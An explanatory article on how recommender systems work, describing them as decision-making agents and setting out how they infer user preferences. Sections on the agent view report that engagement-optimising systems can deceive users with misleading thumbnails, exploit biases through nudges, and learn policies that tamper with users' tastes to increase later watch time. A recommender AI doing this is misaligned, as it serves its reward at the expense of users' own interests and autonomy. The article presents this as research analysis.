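# Recommender systems as decision-making agents: objectives, preference models and effects on users

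## What a recommender system is and how it works

A recommender system, or recommender for short, is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. The items can be videos, posts, songs, news stories, films or products. Recommenders fill the YouTube home page, the For You feeds of TikTok and X, and the rows of titles on Netflix. Amazon deployed the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s. Social media companies made recommenders a central part of their products only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

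Unlike search, recommendation does not require the user to ask for anything. This helps when people cannot know what to ask for. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, give the example of news, since nobody searches for an event they have not heard of. Recommendation also gives the platform more discretion, because no search term limits the results. The EU's Digital Services Act, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines recommender systems more broadly, as any automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or set its relative prominence, including in search results.

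Much of the research on recommender systems is about what the systems optimize for, how they can infer what users want, and how they affect users. The answers depend on how the systems work, and explaining that requires a few terms.

A slate is the list of items a user sees at one time. Engagement is recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicking, watching, liking, replying, sharing or lingering. Stray and colleagues define it more cautiously, as behaviour that people think, perhaps wrongly, correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

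Recommenders learn from two kinds of feedback. People give explicit feedback when they deliberately evaluate something, with a star rating, a thumbs-down or an answer to a survey question. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour, from which the system infers an evaluation. Netflix began with explicit feedback, trying to predict how many stars out of five a subscriber would give a film. Most platforms now rely mainly on implicit feedback, largely because there is so much of it. Survey questions reach a very small fraction of users. By contrast, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of what comes up, leaves more than half a million records, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

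### One request, step by step

Suppose a user, Ana, opens a video app on the train home. She follows a dozen channels, and in the past week she has watched several videos about baking bread and given up on two about football. The app now has to choose which videos to show her.

The first step gathers candidates. YouTube's catalogue holds billions of videos, according to *PLUM*, a paper from YouTube and Google DeepMind (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025). No platform can examine that many items closely for every request, so a fast, rough search cuts the catalogue to between a few hundred and a few thousand. The search is designed to include too many items rather than too few, because a later step can discard a poor candidate but cannot recover one that the search missed. Some of Ana's candidates come from channels she follows and others from the wider catalogue. Similarly, the documentation for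 the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, describes one source that supplies posts from followed accounts and another that searches all posts for ones similar to those the user has engaged with before (X, 2026).

Filters then thin out the candidates. Moderation has already removed items that break the platform's rules. On X, further filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

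For each remaining item, a model predicts how Ana would respond. X's model outputs a probability for each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. Ana's app might predict a 12% chance that she clicks on a sourdough video and a 2% chance that she likes it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the item's ranking score, so the choice of weights has large consequences.

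Sorting by score alone would fill Ana's screen with posts about bread. X's model scores each post separately, so another step reduces repetition by lowering the scores of further posts by the same author before the system selects the top posts. Many other recommenders compare the leading items at this point and vary the topics or sources. X then runs a final check for deleted posts, spam and violent material before showing Ana the slate.

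When Ana scrolls past three videos, watches the fourth for five of its six minutes and closes the app, the platform logs all of this. The viewing histories that He and colleagues use for training record each video, its channel, the time spent watching, the fraction watched and the hours since it was watched. Such logs are harder to interpret than they look because people pay more attention to the top of a list, whatever appears there. A click on the first item is therefore weaker evidence of interest than a click on the tenth.

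The log then becomes training data. He and colleagues report that their model trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, a mix of the latest data and older data. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a closed loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects what they do next. Ana's five minutes will slightly change what she and people with similar histories see tomorrow.

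Engineers have begun to merge these steps. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a single model that generates recommendations directly, without the separate stages. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model handled about a quarter of the company's request traffic. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes software for running such models and reports that it has been used for more than nine months in applications with an average of 400 million daily users. The older design is still used alongside the new one. In Tencent's framework, described in *TGR* (2026), one model decides the whole list and another scores each item separately. With either design, the platform shows items, logs users' responses and retrains.

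### How a system predicts a response

The simplest method, popularity ranking, counts views, downloads or purchases and shows every user the same list, with the items with the highest totals first. It needs no personal data, but it is no use to people with unusual tastes.

Content-based recommendation compares the properties of items. Ana watched videos about bread, so the system looks for others with similar titles, descriptions, images or sound. The method suits new items, which have no record of user behaviour. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced each video's individual identifier in YouTube's home page model with codes computed from the video's content. Overall measures did not change, but click-through measures for new videos rose by 0.59% to 1.11%.

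Collaborative filtering uses other people's behaviour to make recommendations. If many people who watched Ana's bread videos also watched one about repairing old ovens, the system suggests the oven video, without using any information about the videos' subjects. Early Amazon recommendations worked this way, suggesting items that other buyers of the same product had also bought.

A more powerful version, matrix factorisation, came out of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest that the company opened in 2006 with 100 million film ratings. Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each video. Almost all the cells are empty, because nobody has seen more than a sliver of the catalogue. The algorithm computes a short list of numbers for each user and another for each video, chosen so that multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products comes close to the values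 in the filled cells. The same sum then supplies a prediction for the empty ones. With two numbers apiece, the first might happen to track how funny a video is and the second how informative. If Ana's numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, and the sourdough video's are 0.1 and 0.8, the prediction is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74,

a high value for a video she has never seen. Nobody supplies the labels "funny" and "informative", and the algorithm does not need them. A catalogue of billions of posts that changes by the minute defeats the method in this form, but the arithmetic survives. X's candidate search turns users and posts into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts with the largest sums.

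The newest family of models treats a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. He et al. adapted Google's language model Gemini to predict the next video instead of the next word. They gave each video a short code that reflects its content and which other videos appear with it in people's viewing histories. The model receives roughly the 100 most recent watches in order, along with other details about the user and the moment, and generates codes for videos the user might watch next. Unlike the table, this model takes order into account: a week of bread videos after a month of football videos suggests something different from the reverse. When the team added the model's suggestions to YouTube's candidate pool, views of long videos rose by 0.80% compared with giving the best existing model the same number of extra places.

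None of these methods predicts an individual's behavior very well. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms in 2023, and a little over 5% on TikTok. According to the essay, recommenders work in the aggregate, by finding posts that will appeal to very many people and by matching niche material to the minority likely to want it. Users tolerate the misses when they can skip each one with a swipe.

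### Algorithmic and chronological feeds

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. If the platform allows resharing, the feed also includes posts those accounts reshare, so posts can spread from person to person without ranking. An algorithmic feed ranks posts by the user's predicted response and may include posts from accounts the user has never come across. If Ana switched her app to chronological order, the sourdough video from an unknown baker would no longer appear, and a channel that posts twenty times a day would crowd out one that posts weekly.

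Ranking affects which posts people see even when the pool of posts stays the same, because people seldom reach the end of it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

Chronological and algorithmic feeds overlap. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, gave each item a priority that rose with the user's closeness to the poster and fell with the item's age, which put posts in roughly newest-first order. X long kept a separate feed for followed accounts, but an algorithm now ranks that feed by default too. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X, Grok Will Rank Posts For* reported that the company's AI, Grok, puts the most engaging posts at the top, though users can still choose chronological order. In the EU, very large platforms must offer users an option for recommendations that do not rely on profiling them, according to a European Parliament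 summary of the Digital Services Act, and a chronological feed is one way to comply.

Researchers usually measure a recommendation algorithm against a chronological feed. This comparison needs care because switching from one to the other changes both the order of posts and the range of accounts shown, and may change how much time people spend. The chronological feed also reflects whom a person chose to follow and which of those accounts post most, so it is not a fair sample of the available posts.

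### Kinds of evidence

A randomised experiment assigns people to different conditions by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in what the researchers changed. In one such experiment, MusicLab, which Lerman recounts, participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and their success varied widely between settings that were identical at the start. Song quality, which the researchers gauged in a control condition without the ranking, predicted popularity poorly. Even a simple popularity ranking can therefore create hits that song quality does not explain.

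An A/B test is a randomised experiment in which a company gives some users version A of its product and the rest version B. Platforms use these tests to decide what to launch, often on the basis of tiny effects. When Li and colleagues gave YouTube's home page model a fuller description of each video's content, "satisfied engagement", a composite of watch time and actions such as likes and saves, rose by 0.08% across the site. The confidence interval, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.04% to 0.12%. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the measure were watch time alone, the gain would be about three seconds per hour. A/B tests establish cause and effect more firmly than most methods, but only for outcomes the company chose to record.

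Outsiders who cannot alter a platform can still audit it by recording what the system shows to volunteers or to accounts created for the audit, and comparing this with a baseline such as the chronological feed. An audit provides evidence about exposure, but finding out how that exposure affected people requires a further study.

A simulation replaces the users, the platform or both with a computer model. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay simulated a post spreading through a network while the platform made each user less likely to see it. Cutting that likelihood by 10% barely changed the post's reach, but cutting it by 20% shrank the reach tenfold. Under the model's assumptions, small interventions can therefore have disproportionate effects, though the exact figures are not important to the essay. Language models now often play the users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo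 and colleagues, 2026) found that such simulators made up 24.7% of the 2025 papers in its survey of AI agents in recommendation, up from 13.3% the year before. These simulated users behave more like people than a fixed probability does, but how closely they match real users remains an open problem.

Studies of attitudes and well-being often state effects in standard deviations because points on different survey scales aren't comparable. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If users rate their warmth towards a political party from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a change to the feed that raises the average to 52 has an effect of 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person who started at the average and moved up two points would go from scoring higher than 50% of the original group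 to scoring higher than 54%. With a standard deviation of 10, the same two-point change would be an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

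## Recommenders described as agents: what they observe, choose and are rewarded for

Ana's video app observes what she has watched, chooses a slate and learns from her response. Many researchers therefore describe recommenders as agents, as the word is used in decision theory and computer science. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) worked out what this description means when the agent's environment is a person. They define an "intelligent software agent" as a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that further its goals, and updates the model based on the results. Fitness trackers and video games can also qualify. In every case the program's reward, the number its designers want it to maximize, depends on what the user does, so Ana's app gets no reward if she ignores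 the whole slate.

In the simplest version of the model, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. To find it, the agent takes each possible outcome of an action, multiplies its probability by its reward, and adds up the results:

expected reward of action a in state s = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

Here s′ runs over the possible outcomes, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each one is, and U is the reward. If a click counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a sourdough video with a 12% chance of a click has an expected reward of 0.12. Burr and colleagues call U the agent's utility. "Reward" is less confusing because the user also has a utility, which is how good an item or session is for that person by their own considered standard. The app cannot observe the user's utility directly.

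When the agent's reward and the user's utility rise together, the two are in effect cooperating, but there is an element of competition to the extent that they don't. Burr and colleagues point out that technical papers often treat "maximising relevance" and "maximising clicks" as the same goal, although they can differ.

### Coercion, deception, trading and nudging

An agent whose reward depends on a person's behaviour can bring about that behaviour in several ways, which Burr and colleagues classify by mechanism. Coercion removes some of the user's options or attaches conditions to them, as when the app makes Ana sit through an advertisement before the sourdough video starts. Deception leaves the options unchanged but misleads the user about their value, as when a thumbnail advertises a recipe that the video does not contain.

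They call everything else persuasion and divide it into trading and nudging. In a trade, the agent offers something that it expects to benefit both sides. For example, Ana gets a good recipe and the app gets a click. The agent does not adopt Ana's goals, since her benefit is only a means to its reward. A nudge relies on predictable habits and biases, for example by playing the next video unless the user stops it. Nudges can help, as when a fitness tracker prompts its owner to take a walk, or harm, as when a game offers a treat just as a player is about to quit.

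Some real cases are hard to place under one heading. Burr and colleagues cite a German antitrust case that raised the question of whether Facebook had used its popularity to coerce users into accepting its data-collection terms, or had simply set a condition that users could refuse. The log records a click the same way whether it follows a fair offer or a misleading one, so it can't be used to settle such questions either.

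### Prediction, bandits and planning

Researchers have expressed this description mathematically in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the future they take into account. The simplest is supervised prediction followed by sorting, the method that chose Ana's slate on the train. The model is trained on past examples to make predictions, and the training doesn't account for the effect of choosing one item over another.

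The system's log contains responses only to items that the system showed. Suppose one video has a well-established click rate of 5%. Another would get 8%, but the system has shown it to only ten users. The chance that none of them clicked is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 43%. If that happens, a system that always shows the item with the best record so far could never show the better video again.

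The contextual bandit is a model of this problem. Its name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns only about the ones they play. Similarly, in each round the system observes a context, such as Ana's history and the time of day, picks an item and receives a reward for that item alone. It has to divide its choices between exploitation, showing what has worked, and exploration, showing items whose value is uncertain.

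Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, measured the value of exploration on YouTube. For 5% of users, the system drew videos at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable ones, and trained this group's model on the results. These users' watch time was 0.07% higher than that of a group whose model had the same amount of training data but no exploration. The gain is tiny, though it came from a small amount of exploratory data.

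A bandit still ignores part of the problem. As Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, explain, it assumes that the next context does not depend on what the agent has just done. But if Ana watches a video about sourdough starters today, she may well want one about baking the loaf tomorrow. A Markov decision process, or MDP, allows for this. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define its parts for news and social media:

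- The state, s, is the system's record of the situation, such as the user's clicks on each category of content over the last hour, six hours and day.
- The action, a, is the item or slate that the system shows.
- The reward, r, is usually some measure of engagement, such as clicks or likes.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that showing a in state s leads to state s′.
- The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. It normally lies between 0 and 1.

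A policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

E is the average over everything that might happen when the system follows π. With γ at 0, the recommender is myopic, meaning that it maximises reward from the next slate only. Matveev and colleagues, at the Russian internet company VK, set γ to 0.9 for music sessions and counted a like as 1 and a complete listen as 0.1. A like ten tracks from now then counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Chen and colleagues applied discounting to make their estimates less noisy, so the choice of γ does not always express a view about what matters to the user.

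The state is a record of the user that leaves a good deal out. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has the same state for both, so it predicts the same response to an article about national politics, although Alice is more likely to read it.

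### A two-step example

Shani, Brafman and Heckerman argued in *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (2013, first presented in 2002) that recommendation is a sequence of decisions and not just a prediction problem. They describe an electronics shop that can recommend a video camera, with a 50% chance of a sale, or a video recorder, with a 60% chance. The shop may earn more by recommending the camera, because people who buy cameras go on to buy accessories.

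The same thing can happen in Ana's app. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and the app shows one video at a time. It can open with a compilation of baking disasters or with part one of a bread course. Ana has a 75% chance of watching four minutes of the compilation, for an expected reward of 3, and a 50% chance of watching five minutes of the course, for an expected reward of 2.5. A myopic recommender therefore shows the compilation.

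Now add a second step. After the compilation, the best remaining video has an expected reward of 2. If Ana has watched part one of the course, the app can follow it with part two, which has an expected reward of 6. If she skipped part one, the best it can do is again 2. The second step after the course is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

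compilation first: 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8

course first: 2.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.1

The far-sighted policy recommends the course first. The two choices tie when γ is 0.25, and the compilation scores higher when γ is below that. Both policies maximise minutes watched and differ only in how far ahead they count. The calculation does not establish which policy is better for Ana. It would favour an opening video just as much if the video increased her later viewing by changing her tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of learned policy user tampering.

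### Live tests of far-sighted recommenders

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for learning good policies from experience of actions and rewards. A later, longer version of *An MDP-Based Recommender System* reports an early commercial trial at the Israeli online bookshop Mitos between 2002 and 2004. The shop showed three recommendations at a time. The first was always the best according to the MDP, and the system picked the other two partly at random to explore. In the main test, about half of the buyers received recommendations from the MDP, and the others received them from a model that only predicted the next purchase.

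Average profit per session was 28% higher in the MDP group, leaving out the first purchase of each visit, which customers made before seeing any recommendations. When the researchers shuffled customers between the groups at random, a gap at least this large appeared 8% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. With simulated customers, the far-sighted policy earned only slightly more than recommending the most likely purchase, with an average discounted profit of 118.5 shekels compared with 117.0.

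YouTube's catalogue and audience are much larger. Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that adjusts a policy so that choices followed by high reward become more probable. They credited each choice with the reward from the following four to ten hours. The main obstacle was that YouTube's logs recorded the choices of older policies. A video that those policies had promoted heavily would collect a lot of reward in the logs just because many people had seen it.

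The team corrected for this by weighting each record by the probability that the new policy would choose the video, divided by the probability that the old ones had chosen it. If the old policies picked a video 10% of the time and the new one would pick it 2% of the time, each record of it counts as 0.2. Videos that the old policies rarely chose can receive very large weights, so the team capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%.

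In live tests, the basic correction had no significant effect on watch time, but people viewed 0.53% more videos, and the share of suggestions from outside the most heavily promoted videos nearly tripled. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube recommending several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the overall gain as small but real. In each experiment, the old and new models used the same reward and differed in how they learned from the logs, so these tests are not evidence that looking hours ahead is worthwhile.

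*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduced SlateQ, a method for estimating the long-term value of a whole slate. Estimating a separate value for every possible slate is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from a hundred. SlateQ instead estimates a long-term value for each item and combines these values according to how likely the user is to choose each item. This is valid if the user picks at most one item from the slate and what happens next depends only on that item. In a live experiment on the YouTube home page, SlateQ produced significantly more engagement than myopic recommendation.

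Reinforcement learning has since spread, but a system can use it without planning far ahead. According to Matveev and colleagues, OneRec, the Kuaishou model that generates recommendations directly, and a similar system called OxygenREC are trained to align their output with a ranking model's scores, not to maximise long-term reward. Matveev's team trained a policy to maximise reward over a whole music session, and it scored higher than models that predict the next track. They tested it on logged data with simulated responses, so how real listeners would react is unknown.

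### Whether "agent" is the right word

Recommenders can be described as agents even if most deployed ones only predict responses and sort a list, because a system that shows the items with the highest predicted reward is choosing what the user sees next. A weather service also makes predictions, but it does not choose the weather. The recommender's rule is a policy with the discount factor set to zero, so the word "agent" should not be taken to mean that the system plans ahead.

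The objection does identify a real difference between predicting and deciding. Suppose a customer has a 40% chance of buying a novel, or 42% if the shop recommends it, and a 5% chance of buying a cookbook, or 15% if the shop recommends it. A system that ranks books by predicted purchases would recommend the novel, but one that accounts for the effect of its recommendation would choose the cookbook, because recommending it adds ten percentage points instead of two. The bookshop's MDP took the second approach, favouring books that customers were more likely to buy because of the recommendation over those they would probably have bought anyway.

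A platform's testing process also affects what users see. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine at a large platform: engineers form a hypothesis, change the system, run an A/B test, act on the result and start again. This routine is itself an optimiser, and it can reward effects that the recommender never computes. Suppose a company tests two versions of an app for a month, and both are myopic, meaning that they don't plan beyond the next slate. With version A, people watch for 30 minutes a visit and visit eight times, for a total of 240 minutes. With version B, they watch for 27 minutes a visit but visit ten times, for a total of 270 minutes. If the company goes by total watch time, it will pick version B, which has the better long-term return even though neither version planned for it.

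Burr and colleagues make the related point that a design process can find an effective rule of thumb by chance and then exploit it, without any program working out the consequences. This outer optimiser can choose only among versions that somebody has thought of. It also misses effects that appear after the test ends, and one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons ran for five days. Whether a model or a team of engineers selected the policy is essential to judging whether the software plans ahead, but it matters less to how a platform affects its users than which policy ends up running.

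Calling a recommender an agent does not require it to have intentions or awareness. Burr and colleagues mean that such systems make decisions according to preferences and a representation of the environment, and they take no position on whether the systems are moral agents. Even "deception" in their scheme describes what happens to the user. A system that learns from clicks can come to favour misleading thumbnails because they attract clicks. The people who choose the reward and read the test results do have intentions, and what they knew about the effects is a separate matter.

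### Recommenders built on language-model agents

In recent research, "agent" usually has the narrower meaning of a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and keeping a memory. Lin and colleagues place such systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 6. A passive ranker is at level 0, a single agent that plans, acts and checks its work is at level 4, and a group of cooperating agents is at level 5. Level 6, a whole society of agents, is only a concept so far. Level 4 accounts for more than 40% of the papers they reviewed. Besides showing items, systems at these levels may ask the user a question, search the web, filter the candidates or put something in a shopping basket.

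In *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) give the example of a parent planning a themed birthday party. The system asks about colours and diets and learns that the food must be gluten-free. Separate agents then search for cakes, decorations and party favours, another checks that everything matches, and another ranks the results. When the parent later asks for a bigger cake and balloons, the system still has the gluten-free requirement in memory. A conventional ranker cannot ask about diets, so it would have to infer the requirement from past purchases.

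Extra steps do not always improve the recommendations. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo compared a single call to a language model with several multi-agent designs, using the same Amazon shopping histories and candidate items. On representative samples, no multi-agent design improved on the single call without doing worse in some other respect. The more elaborate designs helped mainly users with very varied histories. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo think conventional recommenders are often simpler, cheaper and more predictable for stable, high-volume ranking. Many of the systems that Lin and colleagues surveyed still output an ordinary ranked list.

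Meta has instead used a language-model agent to tune recommenders that are already running. In the first of two trials that Azhar and colleagues describe, a video service drew its candidates from several sources, each with a share of a fixed budget. Engineers had typically set these shares by hand and seldom revised them. Every three days, the new system, CORAL, gives the language model statistics on each source, along with the model's decisions from the previous three cycles and their measured effects. The model proposes new shares, a conventional program adjusts any proposal that would exceed the budget, and the new settings take effect.

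The first round produced a small gain in watch time. In the second, the agent moved the budget too aggressively and the result was neutral. After several more cycles, it reached settings that raised video-viewing sessions by 0.16% and total watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost. When the agent set separate shares for different groups, sessions among new users with little history rose by 0.23%. On another service, CORAL set how much computing power to use for each group of users. This saved millions of dollars a year without a significant change in engagement, and a second round increased the savings by 44%.

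The A/B tests are good evidence that the new settings worked, but weaker evidence of the language model's contribution, because Azhar and colleagues do not compare it with a conventional optimiser adjusting the same settings. They report that a tuning cycle that used to take engineers several weeks now takes a few days. CORAL has thus taken over part of the outer loop of testing and revision. Its operators still choose the objective and budget, and a person supervises the changes, although the team expects automatic limits to gradually replace that supervision as confidence in the agent grows.

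## Inferring what a user wants from what the user does

A recommender cannot directly observe what a user wants, so it must infer the user's preferences from a log of what they did. Every method of inference assumes something about how wants lead to behaviour, and the log alone is seldom enough to confirm that assumption.

### Estimating tastes from ratings and histories

In matrix factorisation, the predicted rating is the product of two short lists of numbers, or vectors, one for the user and one for the item. Ana's vector was (0.2, 0.9). To see where those numbers could come from, suppose she has rated two videos whose vectors the system already has: a bread course at (0.3, 0.7) and a compilation of baking disasters at (0.9, 0.2). On a scale from 0 to 1, she gave the course 0.69 and the compilation 0.36. If her unknown vector is (a, b), then

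0.3a + 0.7b = 0.69

0.9a + 0.2b = 0.36

and the only solution is a = 0.2, b = 0.9.

In practice Ana has rated more videos than any vector can fit exactly, and the videos' vectors are unknown too. The algorithm therefore searches for all the vectors at once, looking for the values that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (r − p · q)² + λ (Σ |p|² + Σ |q|²)

Here r is a rating, p is the user's vector, q is the item's vector and p · q is the predicted rating. The first sum covers only the filled cells of the table. The second part penalises large numbers in the vectors, so that a user with only three ratings does not get an extreme vector.

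A rating doesn't depend only on the user's taste for the item, because some people rate everything harshly. According to AI Engineer's *recommendation systems*, Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky included such biases in their work for the Netflix Prize. If the average film gets 3.6 stars, Ana rates 0.3 below average and a particular film scores 0.5 above it, the model's baseline for her rating is 3.8 stars. Only the difference between her actual rating and 3.8 is attributed to how well the film matches her taste.

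The vectors do not measure anything in Ana's head. Doubling every number in the users' vectors and halving every number in the items' vectors leaves all the predictions unchanged, so both sets of vectors fit the ratings equally well.

Sequence models assign a probability to each video a person might watch next, and training raises the probability of the one they watched. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 3.0 if the model gave the video 5% and 1.6 if it gave it 20%. This training doesn't require the model to represent the person's preferences. For example, it can learn that Ana will probably play the next episode without representing whether she is enjoying the series.

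Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model preferences explicitly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their network takes the slates a user has seen and the choices the user made, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences, which may change over time. A fixed rule combines this distribution with the next slate to predict the user's choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices.

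The researchers tested the network on simulated users because nobody can look up a real user's preferences to check its estimates. After training on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, the network estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the simulated users' true dynamics. This held even when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice rule. The wrong rule predicted choices less well, which suggests that candidate rules could be compared by how well they predict choices in real logs.

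### A model of choice

The usual choice rule is the multinomial logit, "probably the most common model of user choice" according to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. Under the name softmax, it also turns a language model's scores into probabilities for the next token, as *Learning Multinomial Logits in $O(n \log n)$ time* (2026) notes. Each item has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the slate. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) gives a version in which the user can also choose nothing:

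P(choose i from slate S) = e^(p · qᵢ) / (c + Σ e^(p · qⱼ))

The sum runs over the items j in the slate, and c is the weight given to choosing nothing. The product p · q is the same as in matrix factorisation, but here it is used to explain a choice instead of a rating.

Suppose the app shows Ana 100 slates, each with one sourdough video and one football video. She clicks sourdough 30 times, football 10 times and neither 60 times. With c set to 1, the weights that make this record most probable are 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 for sourdough and 10 ÷ 60 = 0.17 for football. Their natural logarithms, −0.69 and −1.79, are the estimated preferences. The gap of 1.1 between them corresponds to a three-to-one ratio of sourdough's weight to football's. With only 40 clicks, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 6.

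The weights also predict what Ana will choose from a new slate. If the app adds a video about repairing ovens, with a weight of 0.25, the model predicts a 26% chance that she picks sourdough, 13% for ovens, 9% for football and 52% for nothing.

The model makes the strong assumption that sourdough stays three times as likely as football, whatever else is in the slate. If the app adds a near copy of the sourdough video to the original pair, the model predicts that Ana will pick a bread video on 46% of slates, up from 30%. Someone who wants to watch one sourdough video is more likely to keep picking bread on 30% of slates, split between the two videos. Extensions such as the mixed logit relax the assumption but require estimating more quantities.

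The model also cannot distinguish strong preferences from consistent clicking. Carroll and colleagues' version multiplies the preference by a number for how reliably the user acts on it, so doubling that number and halving the preferences gives the same choices. A person with strong tastes who clicks carelessly can therefore look the same as a person with mild tastes who clicks carefully.

### When the same clicks have different motives

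In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, two students, Alice and Bob, left identical records, although Alice clicked because she was interested in politics and Bob because of the photos of his friends. Kasirzadeh and Evans represent the interests that a user's recorded behaviour does not capture as a variable outside the recommender's state. They argue that no practical redesign of the state would easily remove the variable's influence on what the user does next.

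Suppose half of the users with this record resemble Alice and would click on an article about national politics 40% of the time. The other half resemble Bob and would click 5% of the time. The best single prediction is 22.5%, which is the average for the group, but no user clicks at that rate. If the system shows the article and a user skips it, the probability that this user resembles Bob rises from 50% to 61%. The user's responses to more articles would improve the estimate.

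More behavioural data helps a recommender infer what users want only when different motives lead to different behaviour that the platform records. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and the watch time can be the same in each case. His example is someone who spends two weeks reading about a disease because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the person stops reading about the disease, but the feed may keep recommending content about it.

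### Correcting for what users saw

Ana may not have clicked on a video because it didn't interest her or because the system never showed it to her. If the system counts every missing click as a dislike, its estimate of her taste will also reflect its own earlier choices about what to show her. Position bias, the extra attention people give to items at the top of a slate, also distorts the click data. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes how researchers measured this bias in web search by tracking people's eyes.

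Inverse-propensity weighting is a standard correction for both problems. The propensity is the probability that the user saw the item. The method divides each recorded response by its propensity, so that responses from unlikely viewings count for more:

estimated response = (1/n) Σ oᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of cases, including those where the user did not see the item, oᵢ is 1 if the user saw the item and 0 otherwise, yᵢ is the response, and pᵢ is the propensity. A user can click on an item only if they saw it, so if yᵢ records clicks, oᵢyᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

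Suppose 80% of people look at the first position and 20% at the fifth. The app shows a sourdough video 100 times in first place and gets 16 clicks. It shows an oven-repair video 100 times in fifth place and gets 6. Each click in first place counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and each click in fifth place counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The estimated click rates among people who looked are therefore 20% for the sourdough video and 30% for the oven-repair video, even though the sourdough video got more clicks. The same formula corrects for items the system rarely shows. If a film had a 10% chance of appearing, a rating of it counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar cases in which the film did not appear.

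The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and none is zero, but it can be far off in a single sample. The figure for the oven video is based on six clicks and has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for the sourdough video, so its ten-point lead could easily be due to chance. If 40% of people look at the fifth position instead of 20%, the oven estimate drops to 15% and the sourdough video is ahead again.

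A platform can measure propensities by shuffling the order for a small share of users, who get worse slates as a result. Engineers can also cap the largest weights, as YouTube's team did when it trained a new policy on logs from older ones. A cap reduces noise but restores some of the original bias. Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being shown, because there are no responses to weight. Even a perfect correction recovers only what people would click on if they saw everything, which in Bob's case would still include the photos of his friends.

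### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. call this wider difficulty an inversion problem. The goal depends on a mental state that the data do not contain, so the analyst must infer that state from behaviour, using a model of how the state produces the behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, and physics is needed to convert that delay into a distance, however many echoes are recorded.

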